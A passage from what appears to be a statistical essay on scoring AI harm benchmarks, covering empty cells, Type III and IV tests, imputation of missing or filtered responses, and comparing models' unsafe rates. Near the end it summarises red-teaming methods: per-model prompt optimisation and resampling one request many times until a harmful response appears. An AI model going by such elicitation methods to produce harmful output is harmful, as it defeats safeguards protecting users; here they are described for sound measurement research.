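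English, by contrast, was usually the safest language, but on privacy its share of acceptable responses was lower than the best other language's by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the gap, because the best result is partly luck.

The tests date from February 2025 or earlier and both models are now old, so current models may have smaller gaps. Given these results, "no interaction" is still a poor default assumption for hazard and language.

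The exercise also had empty cells, because Canada's team translated only some of the prompts into Cantonese and Farsi. Cantonese had prompts for privacy and intellectual property but none for prompt injection, violent crime or non-violent crime. The team found that the models were about as likely to give an unacceptable response in Cantonese as in English. But the missing categories included prompt injection, where the models were weakest, and the tested ones included intellectual property, where they were strongest in most languages. Vij and colleagues say they may have left partly translated languages out of the headline figures. Leaving them out would be better than publishing a Cantonese average that covered only the easier categories.

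*IndicSafe* offers weaker evidence. Only 12.8% of its prompts received the same safety label in all 12 languages for a given model. A rate this low can occur without a strong interaction, because one differing label is enough to break agreement. If each version independently had an 84% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree on that label only about 12% of the time. Random variation in responses and errors by the evaluator could produce much of the disagreement.

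In *IndicSafe*, between 4% and 9% of responses to harmless prompts were refusals across all models and languages, but Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Its refusal rate over all prompts and languages was 35.3%. An additive model fitted to the overall rates for models, languages and categories could easily fail to predict the rate in a cell like Mistral-7B in Punjabi. Because *IndicSafe* has no empty cells, researchers could measure the interaction directly from its response data.

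### What statistical software does with empty cells

Software may leave an empty cell out of an average, fill it with an estimate from a statistical model, or return no result. The output does not always show which it did.

The R package emmeans calculates marginal scores from a fitted model. Its documentation, *Working with messy data*, includes a study of 107 low-income mothers who took a nutrition course. The data record each woman's race, age group, use of food stamps and gain in test score. Only three were Hispanic, and all three were in the same age group, out of four. The example model includes every two-way interaction. The package offers five ways to weight the cells.

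| Weighting | Black women | Hispanic women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.26 | Non-estimable | 2.93 |
| Proportional | 1.93 | Non-estimable | 2.52 |
| Outer (from each factor's totals) | 2.55 | Non-estimable | 3.14 |
| Cells (by number of women) | 0.38 | 1.67 | 2.80 |
| Flat (equal, filled cells only) | 0.69 | 1.25 | 1.61 |

The last two methods return a number for Hispanic women because they give empty cells a weight of zero. The model's estimated gain was 0 for the one woman who received food stamps and 2.5 for the two who did not. Weighting the cells by number of women gives 1.67, and weighting them equally gives 1.25. Both figures come from three women in one age group, but they appear beside averages that cover all four age groups.

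The equal-weights row differs from the flat row only in how it treats empty cells, yet the result for white women changes from 2.93 to 1.61. Some combinations of age and food stamps must therefore be empty for white women too. With equal weights, emmeans filled those cells from the model, which assumes no three-way interaction. The "non-estimable" label marks only scores that the model cannot calculate, so an average that relies on an empty cell may not be labelled.

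The degrees of freedom, or number of independent comparisons in a test, can reveal some of these gaps. With three races and four age groups, the test for their interaction should have (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom. The printed output shows 3 because three of the 12 combinations are empty.

### Type III and Type IV tests

Analysis of variance tests whether a factor matters. When cells have unequal counts, the analyst has to define "matters" precisely, and many packages offer an option called Type III, which the software company SAS introduced in 1976. In a complete table, a Type III test of hazard checks whether all hazards have the same equal-weight marginal score. Textbooks and manuals repeated this without proof for decades before LaMotte proved it for two factors in *A Formula for Type III Sums of Squares* (2018).

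In 1934, the statistician Frank Yates published a formula for testing main effects in unbalanced tables. The formula is undefined if a cell is empty, so the analyst notices the problem. A Type III test still returns a result, but it tests a different hypothesis.

The table below is an example with an empty diagonal, and its labels and rates are invented. SAS's *The Four Types of Estimable Functions* works through the same pattern.

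| Hazard | Typical user | Malicious user | Vulnerable user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Empty | 6% | 2% |
| Hate | 3% | Empty | 5% |
| Weapons | 5% | 4% | Empty |

Type III sets the weights so that the test for hazard is orthogonal to the test for interaction, as it would be in a balanced table. With the weights that SAS prints, the comparison of fraud with weapons becomes

⅔ × 6% + ⅓ × 2% + ⅓ × 3% − ⅓ × 5% − ⅓ × 5% − ⅔ × 4% = −0.3 points.

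The third and fourth terms are the two rates for hate. If the rate for typical hate prompts rose from 3% to 6%, the result would change from −0.3 to +0.7, even though no response about fraud or weapons changed. Only the malicious user persona has data for both fraud and weapons, and its rate is 2 points higher for fraud.

LaMotte shows that no part of either main effect is estimable in this design. The Type III output nevertheless gives two degrees of freedom for each factor, the same as for a complete table, so those two lines look normal. Only the interaction line, with one degree of freedom instead of four, shows that some cells are empty.

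LaMotte quotes Milliken and Johnson's textbook, which says of such hypotheses that "there seems to be no reasonable way to interpret them". LaMotte is less critical and argues that Type III can be useful for exploration, because it examines differences that a strict test of main effects would ignore. For testing a main effect, LaMotte recommends identifying the estimable part, testing only that part, and stating that the test cannot detect the rest. A benchmark report that names a specific effect should follow this stricter advice.

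Type IV tests spread each level's weight evenly over the filled cells that a comparison can use. In the table above, following SAS's steps for fraud and weapons leaves only malicious users, and the result is the direct difference of 2 points. This is easier to interpret, but it creates a different problem. Hate and weapons share only typical users, while fraud and hate share only vulnerable users. The three comparisons are:

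- fraud is 2 points higher than weapons for malicious users;
- weapons is 2 points higher than hate for typical users;
- hate is 3 points higher than fraud for vulnerable users.

These results are circular, so they cannot rank the hazards. In a complete table, any two differences between three marginal scores determine the third. In this table they do not, so a test with two degrees of freedom must use two of the three comparisons, and each pair gives a different hypothesis, which is why a Type IV test may not be unique. SAS notifies users when this happens and suggests that they may need to define their own comparisons.

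In another SAS example, the first two levels of each factor form a complete two-by-two block, and the third level of one factor appears only with the third level of the other. Type IV compares the first two levels within the block and gives the third a weight of zero. The comparison is sensible, but a reader who sees only the label "main effect" would not know that it omits the third level.

Packages can also give different results under the same label. LaMotte notes that the Type III option in the R package car does not always match SAS's. An analyst with empty cells should therefore write out the intended comparison as a weighted sum of cells instead of choosing a numbered type.

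### Bounds without a model

An unsafe rate cannot be below 0% or above 100%, which is enough to put limits on a score without any assumption about interaction. Let *w* be the total weight on the empty cells and *m* the weighted average rate in the filled ones. The score then lies between

(1 − *w*) × *m* and (1 − *w*) × *m* + *w*.

Suppose that one of 12 equally weighted cells is empty and the other 11 average 3%. The lower bound is 11 × 3% / 12 = 2.75%, and the upper bound is 2.75% + 100% / 12 ≈ 11.1%. The range is as wide as the weight on the empty cell, here 8.3 points, whatever the results in the other cells.

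These bounds treat the 3% as exact. If its 95% interval runs from 2% to 4%, using the ends of that interval widens the bounds to 1.8% and 12%.

The upper bound is often too high to be useful, because few models respond unsafely to every prompt in a cell. An analyst can narrow the range by stating a limit for the missing rate. If the missing rate is at most 20%, the score is at most 4.4%. For the score to exceed 4%, the missing rate would have to be above (4% − 2.75%) × 12 = 15%. Readers can judge whether a rate that high is plausible more easily than they can judge whether two factors interact on the log-odds scale.

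Knowing the direction of an effect can raise the lower bound. Since malicious users usually drew more unsafe responses than typical users in the tests by Vidgen and colleagues, an analyst might assume that the unobserved rate of unsafe responses for malicious users under suicide and self-harm is at least as high as the rate for typical users. This is a weaker assumption than a specific difference between the two rates, but it could still be wrong, because the pattern did not hold for every model and hazard.

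### What to report

How the analyst treats a gap should depend on its cause. The analyst should exclude a structural gap from the definition of the score rather than fill it. In v0.5, an estimate for vulnerable users asking about weapons would describe prompts that the benchmark's definitions exclude, and no test within those definitions could confirm or refute it. Including the cell in the bounds would also mislead, because it would add uncertainty about something the score was never meant to cover.

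This rule gives builders an incentive to call inconvenient gaps structural. In v0.5, seven of the 21 combinations of hazard and persona are empty, so the bounds are 33 points wide if all combinations have equal weight. If builders class six of those gaps as structural, 15 combinations remain in scope and only one is empty, so the width falls to 6.7 points. Builders should therefore publish the reason for each exclusion before they see any results, so that readers who disagree can put the cell back and recalculate.

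When a combination is in scope but has no prompts, the simplest honest option is to restrict the claim to the filled cells and name the missing ones. "The average unsafe rate is 3% over the 14 combinations tested" is valid, but leaving out "over the 14 combinations tested" in a summary makes it misleading.

Comparing levels takes more care because each level should cover the same conditions. The analyst can look for a complete sub-table, a set of rows and columns with no empty cells. In v0.5, the analyst can compare all seven hazards for typical users, typical with malicious users across the six hazards with prompts for both, and typical with vulnerable users for suicide and self-harm. These comparisons are narrower than a full table would allow, but none requires an assumption about missing cells.

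emmeans gives similar advice for the nutrition data: compare only Black and white women, or compare all three groups within the one age group they share. In that age group, the gain was 11.2 points higher with food stamps for Black women, 5.6 points higher for white women and 2.5 points lower for Hispanic women. The last difference has a standard error of 6.6 points because it comes from three people. A complete sub-table can still contain thin cells.

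If the claim has to cover the whole table, the analyst should publish the bounds and can add a prediction from a statistical model. The analyst should state the prediction's scale and its assumption about interaction, and preferably give a second prediction on another scale. When only one AI model's responses are missing from a cell, the prediction can also use other AI models' results in that cell. This method cannot help with an empty cell, because no AI model has results there.

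Writing prompts for the cell is the only option that produces evidence about the cell itself, and even a small number helps. If a model answers 60 new independent prompts without an unsafe response, the 95% upper confidence limit on the cell's unsafe-response rate is about 5%. In the example with 12 cells, this reduces the cell's maximum contribution to the score from 8.3 points to 0.4. This result would not show that the cell is safe enough for a severe hazard, but it would rule out the very high rates that make the bounds so wide.

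## Filling in missing results by imputation

Imputation replaces a missing result with a value predicted from other results. It cannot fill an empty cell, where no model has results, but it can help when a model's response to a prompt is missing, because other models' results on that prompt show how dangerous the prompt is.

A model with no results on any of the Hindi prompts falls between these two cases. Other models' results show which Hindi prompts are difficult, but there is no data on whether this model is unusually weak in Hindi.

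### Why the result is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which results are missing.

| Mechanism | Definition | Benchmark case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The chance of a gap is unrelated to the model, the prompt or the result | A server fault causes timeouts at random moments |
| Missing at random | The chance depends only on things the analyst can see, such as the language | A laboratory runs the Hindi prompts only on its larger models |
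| Missing not at random | Among cases that look alike to the analyst, the chance still depends on the missing result | A filter blocks responses because they are unsafe |

If results are missing completely at random, dropping them reduces precision but causes no bias. If they are missing at random, the analyst can correct the score by comparing similar cases, as post-stratification does for failed rewrites. If they are missing not at random, the analyst cannot correct the score from the available data, because those data contain no information about the results that the filter removed.

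The type of fault that caused a missing result does not by itself show whether the result is missing at random. A model that complies with a harmful request usually writes more than one that refuses in a sentence, so a strict time limit may remove mostly unsafe responses. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) lists safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, as missing completely at random. That classification does not suit a harm benchmark, where a refusal is scored as a safe response and whether a response is blocked depends on what it or the prompt contains.

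Whether other models' answers can help predict a missing result also depends on what the filter reads. They can help if an input filter removed the result, because that filter reads only the prompt, which is the same for every model. An output filter reads the model's own response, and other models' answers don't show what it removed.

### Scoring blocked responses

In this invented example, a cell has 200 prompts, and a filter blocks 20 of them for model A. The model answers the other 180, nine of them unsafely.

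| Treatment of the 20 blocked prompts | Unsafe responses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 9 of 180 | 5.0% |
| Count them as safe | 9 of 200 | 4.5% |
| Count them as unsafe | 29 of 200 | 14.5% |

The score is 4.5% if the test is of the whole product, but the true score could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5% if the test is of the model without its filter. Dropping the blocked prompts amounts to assuming that A would have responded unsafely to 5% of them, the same rate as for the rest, which is implausible if the filter works.

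Another model's results can narrow the range. Suppose model B has no filter and answered all 200 prompts. It gave six unsafe responses to the 180 prompts that A answered (3.3%) and six to the 20 blocked ones (30%). The blocked prompts were therefore much more likely than the others to elicit unsafe responses, at least from B.

The simplest imputation gives each model a row effect and each prompt, or group of prompts, a column effect. On the prompts that both models answered, A's odds of an unsafe response were 9/171 and B's were 6/174, a ratio of 1.53. Multiplying B's odds on the blocked prompts, 6/14, by 1.53 gives A a predicted unsafe rate of 40% on those prompts. That is about eight unsafe responses, which brings A's score to 8.5%. If we instead add the percentage-point difference between the models' unsafe rates on the shared prompts to B's rate on the blocked prompts, A's score is 7.7%.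 Both calculations assume no interaction, this time between model and prompt.

They also assume an input filter. If an output filter blocked these 20 responses because each was unsafe, the score without the filter would be 14.5%, and the analyst could not detect the error from B's results. An analyst who cannot rule this out can raise the predicted odds of an unsafe response. Doubling them gives a score of 10.2%, and multiplying them by five gives 12.2%. The analyst can also report how many of the missing responses would have to be unsafe to change a decision. With a limit of 10%, A fails if more than 11 of the 20 would have been unsafe.

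### Filling in ranks

Estimating row and column effects requires comparable units in every column, but many benchmark collections mix accuracy, error and other measures. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* by filling in ranks instead of scores. Earlier studies had mostly discarded systems with missing scores or averaged the available scores.

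For each task, their method considers every complete ranking that agrees with the known results. Suppose A beat B on a task and nobody tested C. C could come first, second or third, so it ranks above A in one of the three possible rankings and above B in two. The method adds up these pairwise shares across tasks and uses the Borda count, a voting rule, to order the systems by their totals.

Himmi and colleagues tested the method on four collections of language tasks and on a new set of over 131 million scores for individual test items. They removed scores at random and measured the correlation between each method's new ranking and its ranking from the complete data. When 5% to 40% of task scores were missing, the correlation was more than 0.1 higher for their method than for simple averaging.

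This test measures stability more than accuracy, because it compared each method's results with that method's own complete ranking. The method also places an untested system near the middle of a task's ranking, however badly that system did on other tasks. In a harm benchmark, a developer could improve a model's overall rank by leaving its worst hazard untested. Ranks don't show the size of differences, so unsafe rates of 0.1% and 0.2% could be as far apart in rank as 0.1% and 40%.

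### Low-rank matrix completion

With results from many models, an analyst can let some interactions into the prediction. Low-rank matrix completion describes each model by a few numbers, *u*, and each column by the same quantity of numbers, *v*. With two numbers each (rank 2), the formula is

prediction = overall average + model effect + column effect + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂.

If *v*₁ were high for Hindi prompts and low for English ones, a model with a high *u*₁ would have higher predicted values in Hindi than the row and column effects alone would give. An algorithm fits both sets of numbers to the known results, so the analyst does not choose what they represent. It starts with random values, fits the model numbers while holding the column numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats until the values settle. A penalty on large numbers limits overfitting.

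Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used this method on public scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, mostly tests of capability. Of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs, 2,604 (23.3%) had a score. They converted percentages to log-odds, put the benchmarks on a common scale, fitted the rank-2 formula and converted the predictions back.

To test the method, they hid a random half of each model's known scores. Their predictions had a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when they predicted every score from the benchmark's average. Leaderboards completed with the predictions ranked 83.8% of model pairs correctly, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

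All the hidden scores came from combinations that somebody had chosen to run and publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that popular models on popular benchmarks are overrepresented, which violates the uniform sampling assumed by the standard guarantees for matrix completion. The unpublished 77% may be harder to predict, particularly if developers left out results that looked bad. An update in August 2026 enlarged the table to 129 models and 253 benchmarks and reduced the median error to 4.4 points, but it still hid scores at random in the same way.

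The predictions were much worse for models with few known scores. In a separate test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for 27 models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of that improvement comes from counting each known score as a prediction with zero error.

### Item response models

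Matrix completion can also work on individual responses, but these are yes-or-no results. Item response models, which come from educational testing, are designed for such data. Applied to a harm benchmark, the common two-parameter version is

chance of a safe response = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*θ + *b*))).

Here θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, *b* is how easy the prompt is to answer safely, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The analyst estimates all three from the available responses, then uses the formula to predict the missing ones. For example, two models with θ of 1 and −1 have unsafe rates of 5% and 27% on a prompt with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, but 10% and 14% on a prompt with *a* = 0.2 and the same *b*.

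Since *a* cannot be negative, the model with the higher θ is at least as safe on every prompt. The formula therefore cannot describe a model that is safer than a rival in English but less safe in Hindi. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that one trait may not be enough and mention an extension with several.

They developed a faster way to fit the two-parameter version and tested it on simulated answers from 1,000 models to 1,000 questions, under all three missingness mechanisms:

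- **Completely at random:** they deleted up to 80% of the answers, and accuracy fell as more went missing.
- **At random:** they made deletion more likely for models and questions further down the list. The simulation had assigned abilities and difficulties without regard to position, so these gaps were unrelated to the answers. This was hardly a harder test than the previous one.
- **Not at random:** they chose some questions at random and deleted every wrong answer to them. They report that their method still ranked models and questions well, while the standard R package mirt consistently failed to return estimates.

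The third test most resembles an output filter. Such deletions can leave a ranking of models intact because the other questions are complete, but the unsafe rate itself is harder to recover. In a harm benchmark, every remaining response to an affected prompt would be safe. The fitting formula uses only the remaining responses and has no term for why the others are missing, so its estimates will tend to make those prompts look safer than they are.

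Harm benchmarks also make the fitting difficult, because almost every model responds safely to many of the prompts. The mirt package failed on four of the six large real benchmarks that Qu and colleagues tried, and they name nearly constant answers as a common cause of such failures.

### Correcting the predictions

All these methods can produce biased predictions. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, estimate the bias on prompts that the model did answer and then remove it:

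score = average prediction over all prompts + average of (actual − predicted) over the tested prompts.

Suppose a model answers a random 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts. The method predicts an unsafe rate of 3% over all 1,000 prompts and 3.5% over the 200 tested prompts, but the actual rate on those 200 is 5%. The corrected score is 3% + (5% − 3.5%) = 4.5%. The method predicts each tested prompt from a fit that leaves out the new models' results on that prompt, so that no result helps to predict itself.

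Fisch and colleagues tested this with matrix completion on five datasets covering instruction following, general knowledge, sourced answers, translation and software repair. When they tested only a small share of the prompts, imputation made the confidence intervals more than 20% narrower on average. The intervals contained the true score about 90% of the time, as intended. Without the correction, imputation produced intervals that contained the true score less often than intended, and it sometimes increased the error.

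They also compared prediction methods on the two datasets with yes-or-no results, using half of the prompts. Matrix completion narrowed the intervals by about 11% on both datasets, while a two-parameter item response model narrowed them by only 2% and 6%.

The guarantee depends on choosing the tested prompts independently of their content, as an evaluator does by running a random fifth of them to save money. It no longer applies when a filter blocks prompts based on their content, because the correction then comes only from prompts that passed, and the prediction errors may be different for the blocked ones.

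### Multiple imputation

A single filled-in value looks as certain as a real result. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling the gaps several times with random draws from the prediction, including draws of the uncertain effects behind it. The analyst calculates the score for each completed dataset and combines the results with a rule from the statistician Donald Rubin:

total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*) × *B*,

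where *m* is the number of completed datasets, *W* is the average of their ordinary sampling variances, and *B* is the variance of the score between them.

Suppose five draws for model A give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 unsafe responses among the 20 blocked prompts. The five scores range from 6.5% to 10.5% and average 8.5%. In squared percentage points, *W* is 3.9 and *B* is 2.5, so the total variance is 3.9 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 6.9. The standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 2.0 if the analyst had filled the gaps once and treated the values as real. Real analyses often use 20 or more draws.

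The rule covers uncertainty only within the assumed statistical model. If an output filter removed 20 unsafe responses, the draws will be too low on average and their spread will not show this bias, so the analyst still needs the earlier check with higher predicted odds.

### Whether the results carry over to harm benchmarks

None of the four studies tested imputation on a harm benchmark with real missing responses. Zeng and Papailiopoulos come closest, because their table includes one suite of safety tests. For each benchmark, they identified the other benchmark that best predicted its scores. The median correlation between the two was 0.97. The safety suite had the lowest correlation, 0.62, and its best predictor was a coding test. One suite is limited evidence, and some of the high correlations were computed from as few as five models. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that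 general capability scores can fill gaps in safety scores.

Low unsafe rates cause a further problem, because an error of 4.6 points would exceed the reference model's unsafe rate for every hazard in v0.5. Errors in points tend to shrink as scores approach zero, but they can remain large relative to the score. For OmniDocBench, a test of reading documents, the median error from the best single predictor was 2.4 points but 132% of the true score.

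Rare outcomes also limit how much imputation can add to precision. Under the method of Fisch and colleagues, the width of the interval relative to no imputation is about

√(1 − (1 − *f*) × *r*²),

where *f* is the share of prompts tested and *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual results. When *f* is 10%, a 20% narrower interval requires an *r* of 0.63. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 2% of prompts, and the predictions correctly identify a tenth of the prompts on which its rate is 15%. That would be very useful for finding dangerous prompts, but *r* would be only 0.31 and the interval would be just 4% narrower.

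Interactions matter more here than in a general ranking. If Mistral-7B's Punjabi responses in *IndicSafe* had been missing, imputation from the other results would probably not have predicted its unusually high refusal rate there. Partial pooling has a similar weakness in thin cells, but those cells have at least a few results that can contradict the prediction.

Imputation is most credible for scattered technical failures and least credible when a filter or a developer's choice removes a whole block of results. It also matters least for scattered failures. If 1% of responses are missing, the best and worst possible scores differ by one point.

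### Testing an imputation method

A test of imputation that hides random responses is too easy if the real gaps are whole cells. Suppose a model's unsafe rate is about 3% everywhere except on Hindi fraud prompts, where it is 30%. If an analyst hides 10 of 100 Hindi fraud responses at random, the prediction can draw on the other 90 and may be close to 30%. If the analyst hides all 100, the prediction may be close to 3%.

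The hidden results should resemble the real gaps:

1. List which models lack results, in which cells and for what reason.
2. Choose similar blocks that do have results. If a model lacks one cell, hide all of another model's responses in that cell. If it lacks a language, hide the whole language. Keep prompts from the same seed together.
3. Refit the imputation from the beginning without the hidden block, including any choice of rank or penalty, and predict the block's unsafe rate.
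4. Compare the predicted and measured rates. Report the median error, the largest error, whether predictions tend to be too low, and how often the prediction interval contains the measured rate.
5. Recalculate the scores with the predictions in place of the hidden results. Count how many pairs of models change order and how many grades change.
6. Repeat for many models and cells, and compare the method with a simple baseline, such as the other models' average rate in the cell.

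The share of correctly predicted responses is a poor measure. If 3% of responses are unsafe, predicting "safe" every time is correct 97% of the time but misses every unsafe response.

When results are missing because a filter blocked the responses, the analyst needs to choose which results to hide differently. The analyst can run the same filter, or a similar one, on the prompts and responses of a model that has complete results, hide the results for anything the filter would have blocked, and try to predict them. This test shows how large the bias could be, although the filter may behave differently with another model's responses.

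Measured rates also contain chance error. In a cell with 50 independent prompts and a true rate of 4%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so even a perfect prediction of the true rate would often differ from the measured rate by two or three points. Cells with more prompts give a more precise test.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos took a step towards this kind of test when they checked the choice of rank 2. They removed the 17 newest models as a block, then used the older models and two thirds of each new model's scores to predict the rest. The test therefore does not show how well the method predicts a model's scores on a whole group of related benchmarks it has never been tested on.

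### When to publish an imputed score

Running the prompts that lack results is usually cheaper and always more convincing than predicting the results. Imputation makes sense when those prompts can't be run, for instance because the developer has withdrawn the model, or when a full run costs too much and the evaluator has tested a random sample.

An imputed score is fit to publish if it meets four conditions:

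- Other models have results on the same prompts.
- The analyst knows why the results are missing, and either the cause does not depend on the missing response or the published range allows for that dependence.
- The errors in the whole-cell test are small compared with the differences that readers will use the score to judge.
- The score describes the model and does not decide whether it passes a safety limit.

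The last condition is strict because an imputed pass could certify a model in a cell where nobody observed its behavior. Certification should rest on actual responses, unless the model would pass even with the worst possible values for the missing results.

The published table should mark every imputed value with a symbol and give the share of responses behind it that are imputed. It should also give the interval from multiple imputation and the lowest and highest scores that the missing responses allow. For model A, the entry could read "8.5%\*, 10% of responses imputed, 95% interval 3% to 14%, possible range 4.5% to 14.5%". A note should state the method, the reason for the gap and the error in the whole-cell test. The data file should have a separate column for imputed values, so that later analysts do not use them as real responses to predict something else.

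## When two models' scores can be compared

People usually use harm benchmarks to compare models, and a comparison on the same prompts can be sound even when neither score means much on its own. The effect of an uneven mix of prompts on that comparison depends on whether one model is safer in every cell or only in some.

### Same prompts, same weights

Let *p*A and *p*B be two models' unsafe rates in a cell, and let *w* be the weight that both scores give the cell. Then

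score of A − score of B = Σ *w* × *p*A − Σ *w* × *p*B = Σ *w* × (*p*A − *p*B).

Each weight multiplies both models' rates, so the difference between their scores is the weighted average of the cell differences. It must therefore lie between the smallest and largest of those differences. If model A has a lower rate than model B in every filled cell, every difference (A minus B) is negative, and A has the lower score under any weights on those cells.

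When the cells disagree, the weights decide the ranking. Suppose A has unsafe rates of 1% with typical users and 6% with malicious users, while B has 2% and 4%. If typical users have weight *w*, the difference in percentage points is

*w* × (1 − 2) + (1 − *w*) × (6 − 4) = 2 − 3*w*.

A scores better than B only if *w*, the first cell's weight, is above two thirds. In general, this crossover weight equals B's advantage in the second cell divided by the sum of that advantage and A's advantage in the first, here 2/(1 + 2).

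In MLCommons v0.5, typical users account for at most 35% of the prompts in any hazard that also has malicious users, so B would have the better pooled score on all six of those hazards. B also does better when the user types are weighted equally, with 3.0% unsafe responses against A's 3.5%. If only 10% of users are malicious, A does better, with 1.5% against B's 2.2%. The crossover weight is one third, so a buyer who doesn't know the exact mix can still choose A as the safer model if malicious users send less than a third of the requests.

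A design with more than two cells has no single crossover weight, because which model scores higher overall also depends on how the weight is spread among the cells that favour each model. The analyst can publish the difference between the models' scores in each cell and name the cells in which the lead changes.

Two models often change order from one part of a capability test to another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports. Results also differed by context in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), which compared models before and after training against one kind of bias. The overall results showed no side effects on other kinds, but in ambiguous situations the trained models did significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

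### A cell that is empty for both models

Two models with the same empty cell can still be compared over the filled cells. If the claim has to cover the missing cell too, the analyst can bound the difference much as for a single score. The two rates in the missing cell could differ by up to 100 points in either direction. With a total weight *w* on the empty cells and an average difference *d* in the filled ones, the overall difference lies between

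(1 − *w*) × *d* − *w* and (1 − *w*) × *d* + *w*.

This range is 2*w* wide, twice as wide as the range for one model's score. Suppose one of 12 equally weighted cells is empty, and A averages 3% and B averages 5% in the other 11. A's overall score minus B's is between −10.2 and +6.5 points, so the bounds alone are not enough to tell which model is safer.

Reporting what would reverse the ranking is more useful. The ranking reverses only if A's rate in the missing cell is more than 11 × 2 = 22 points above B's. An analyst who assumes that neither rate exceeds 20% can therefore conclude that A is safer overall, though perhaps by only 0.2 points.

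### How different mixes reverse a comparison

The results so far assume that both scores use the same weights. If the weights differ, a model can be safer in every cell and still have the worse score, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The rates in this example are invented.

| Model | Rate in easy cell | Rate in hard cell | Share of scored prompts in hard cell | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
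| A | 1% | 20% | 80% | 16.2% |
| B | 2% | 25% | 20% | 6.6% |

A is safer in both cells, but its pooled score is 9.6 points worse. On B's mix, A would have scored 4.8%. A's harder mix raises its score by 11.4 points, while its safer behaviour lowers it by only 1.8 points. With equal weights, A scores 10.5% and B 13.5%, which correctly ranks A as safer.

*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines a related conflict between averages over single items and measures of a whole dataset. Accuracy is immune because every item adds exactly one to the denominator, but precision is not, because its denominator depends on the model's output. An unsafe rate over a fixed set of prompts behaves like accuracy. If an analyst instead divides unsafe responses by non-refusals, the mix of prompts counted depends on which ones each model refuses, and a reversal becomes possible.

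Missing responses can unintentionally change the mix of responses being scored. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports an evaluator's labels for Llama 3 8B's responses in ten languages. The evaluator labelled none of the 314 English responses invalid, but it labelled 94 of the 311 Swahili responses (30%) invalid. Among the valid responses, 2.9% were unsafe in English and 59% in Swahili.

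If an analyst drops the invalid responses and pools these two languages, the unsafe rate is 26%. A second model with the same unsafe rate in each language but no invalid responses would score 31%. It would look five points less safe only because it gave more usable answers in Swahili. The loss can be larger. In *IndicSafe*, the evaluator labeled 53.8% of Qwen's Odia responses ambiguous, so discarding them would remove more than half of Qwen's data in that language.

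The simplest remedy is to compare the models only on prompts for which both have a valid result. Fixed cell weights also correct for differences in the mix of cells, but not for differences in which prompts have valid results within each cell. If a filter blocked A's worst responses, both methods still make A look better than it is, and the analyst needs the range of possible values described under imputation.

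Changing the benchmark version or the set of languages also changes the mix of test cases behind a score. v0.5 and AILuminate have different personas, hazards, prompts and evaluators, so a fall from 4% on one to 3% on the other is not evidence of progress. An average over six languages can be compared with an average over ten only if the analyst recalculates both over the languages they share.

The two scores may also describe different kinds of system. Ghosh and colleagues accessed some models through the developer's interface, where the developer may have added safeguards. Open models may lack these unless the tester installs the recommended filters. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns against assuming that a model's results through a developer's programming interface also hold for the same model in the developer's chatbot.

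### Prompts adapted to each model

Some testers rewrite prompts until one works against the model. In a study by the company PRISM Eval, described by Ghosh and colleagues, fewer than five rounds of optimisation raised the prompts' success rate from 8% to 78%. Techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against others, so a fixed set of prompts may miss each model's weakness. But if every model gets its own prompts, the paired result no longer applies.

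The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is guidance from government institutes, recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do under suitable conditions. The guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, but the distinction between prompts and scoring is useful there too. Testers can adapt the wording to each model while keeping the list of harmful goals, the number of attempts allowed and the definition of success the same.

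Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine attack success rates, the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves. They argue that two such rates are comparable if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the test measures those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

One published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the two rates measured different things. For the attack with the 89% rate, 392 responses to each prompt were generated under 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The other attack had a single response per prompt. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be harmful.

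Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They sent each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a setting that makes responses highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best purpose-built attack in an earlier study had a reported success rate of 88%, though with a different judge.

The same error can affect a comparison of models. Suppose models A and B each respond unsafely 2% of the time to every prompt. If the tester samples A once per prompt and B five times, and counts a prompt as a failure when any response is unsafe, A scores 2% and B scores 9.6%. Kaur points out that changing the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling can change the measured harm rate even when the model stays the same.

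### Relative grades

AILuminate, like v0.5, grades a model mainly by the ratio of its score to a reference score. The ratio determines every grade except the highest.

| AILuminate grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses unsafe |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
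| Poor | 3 times or more |

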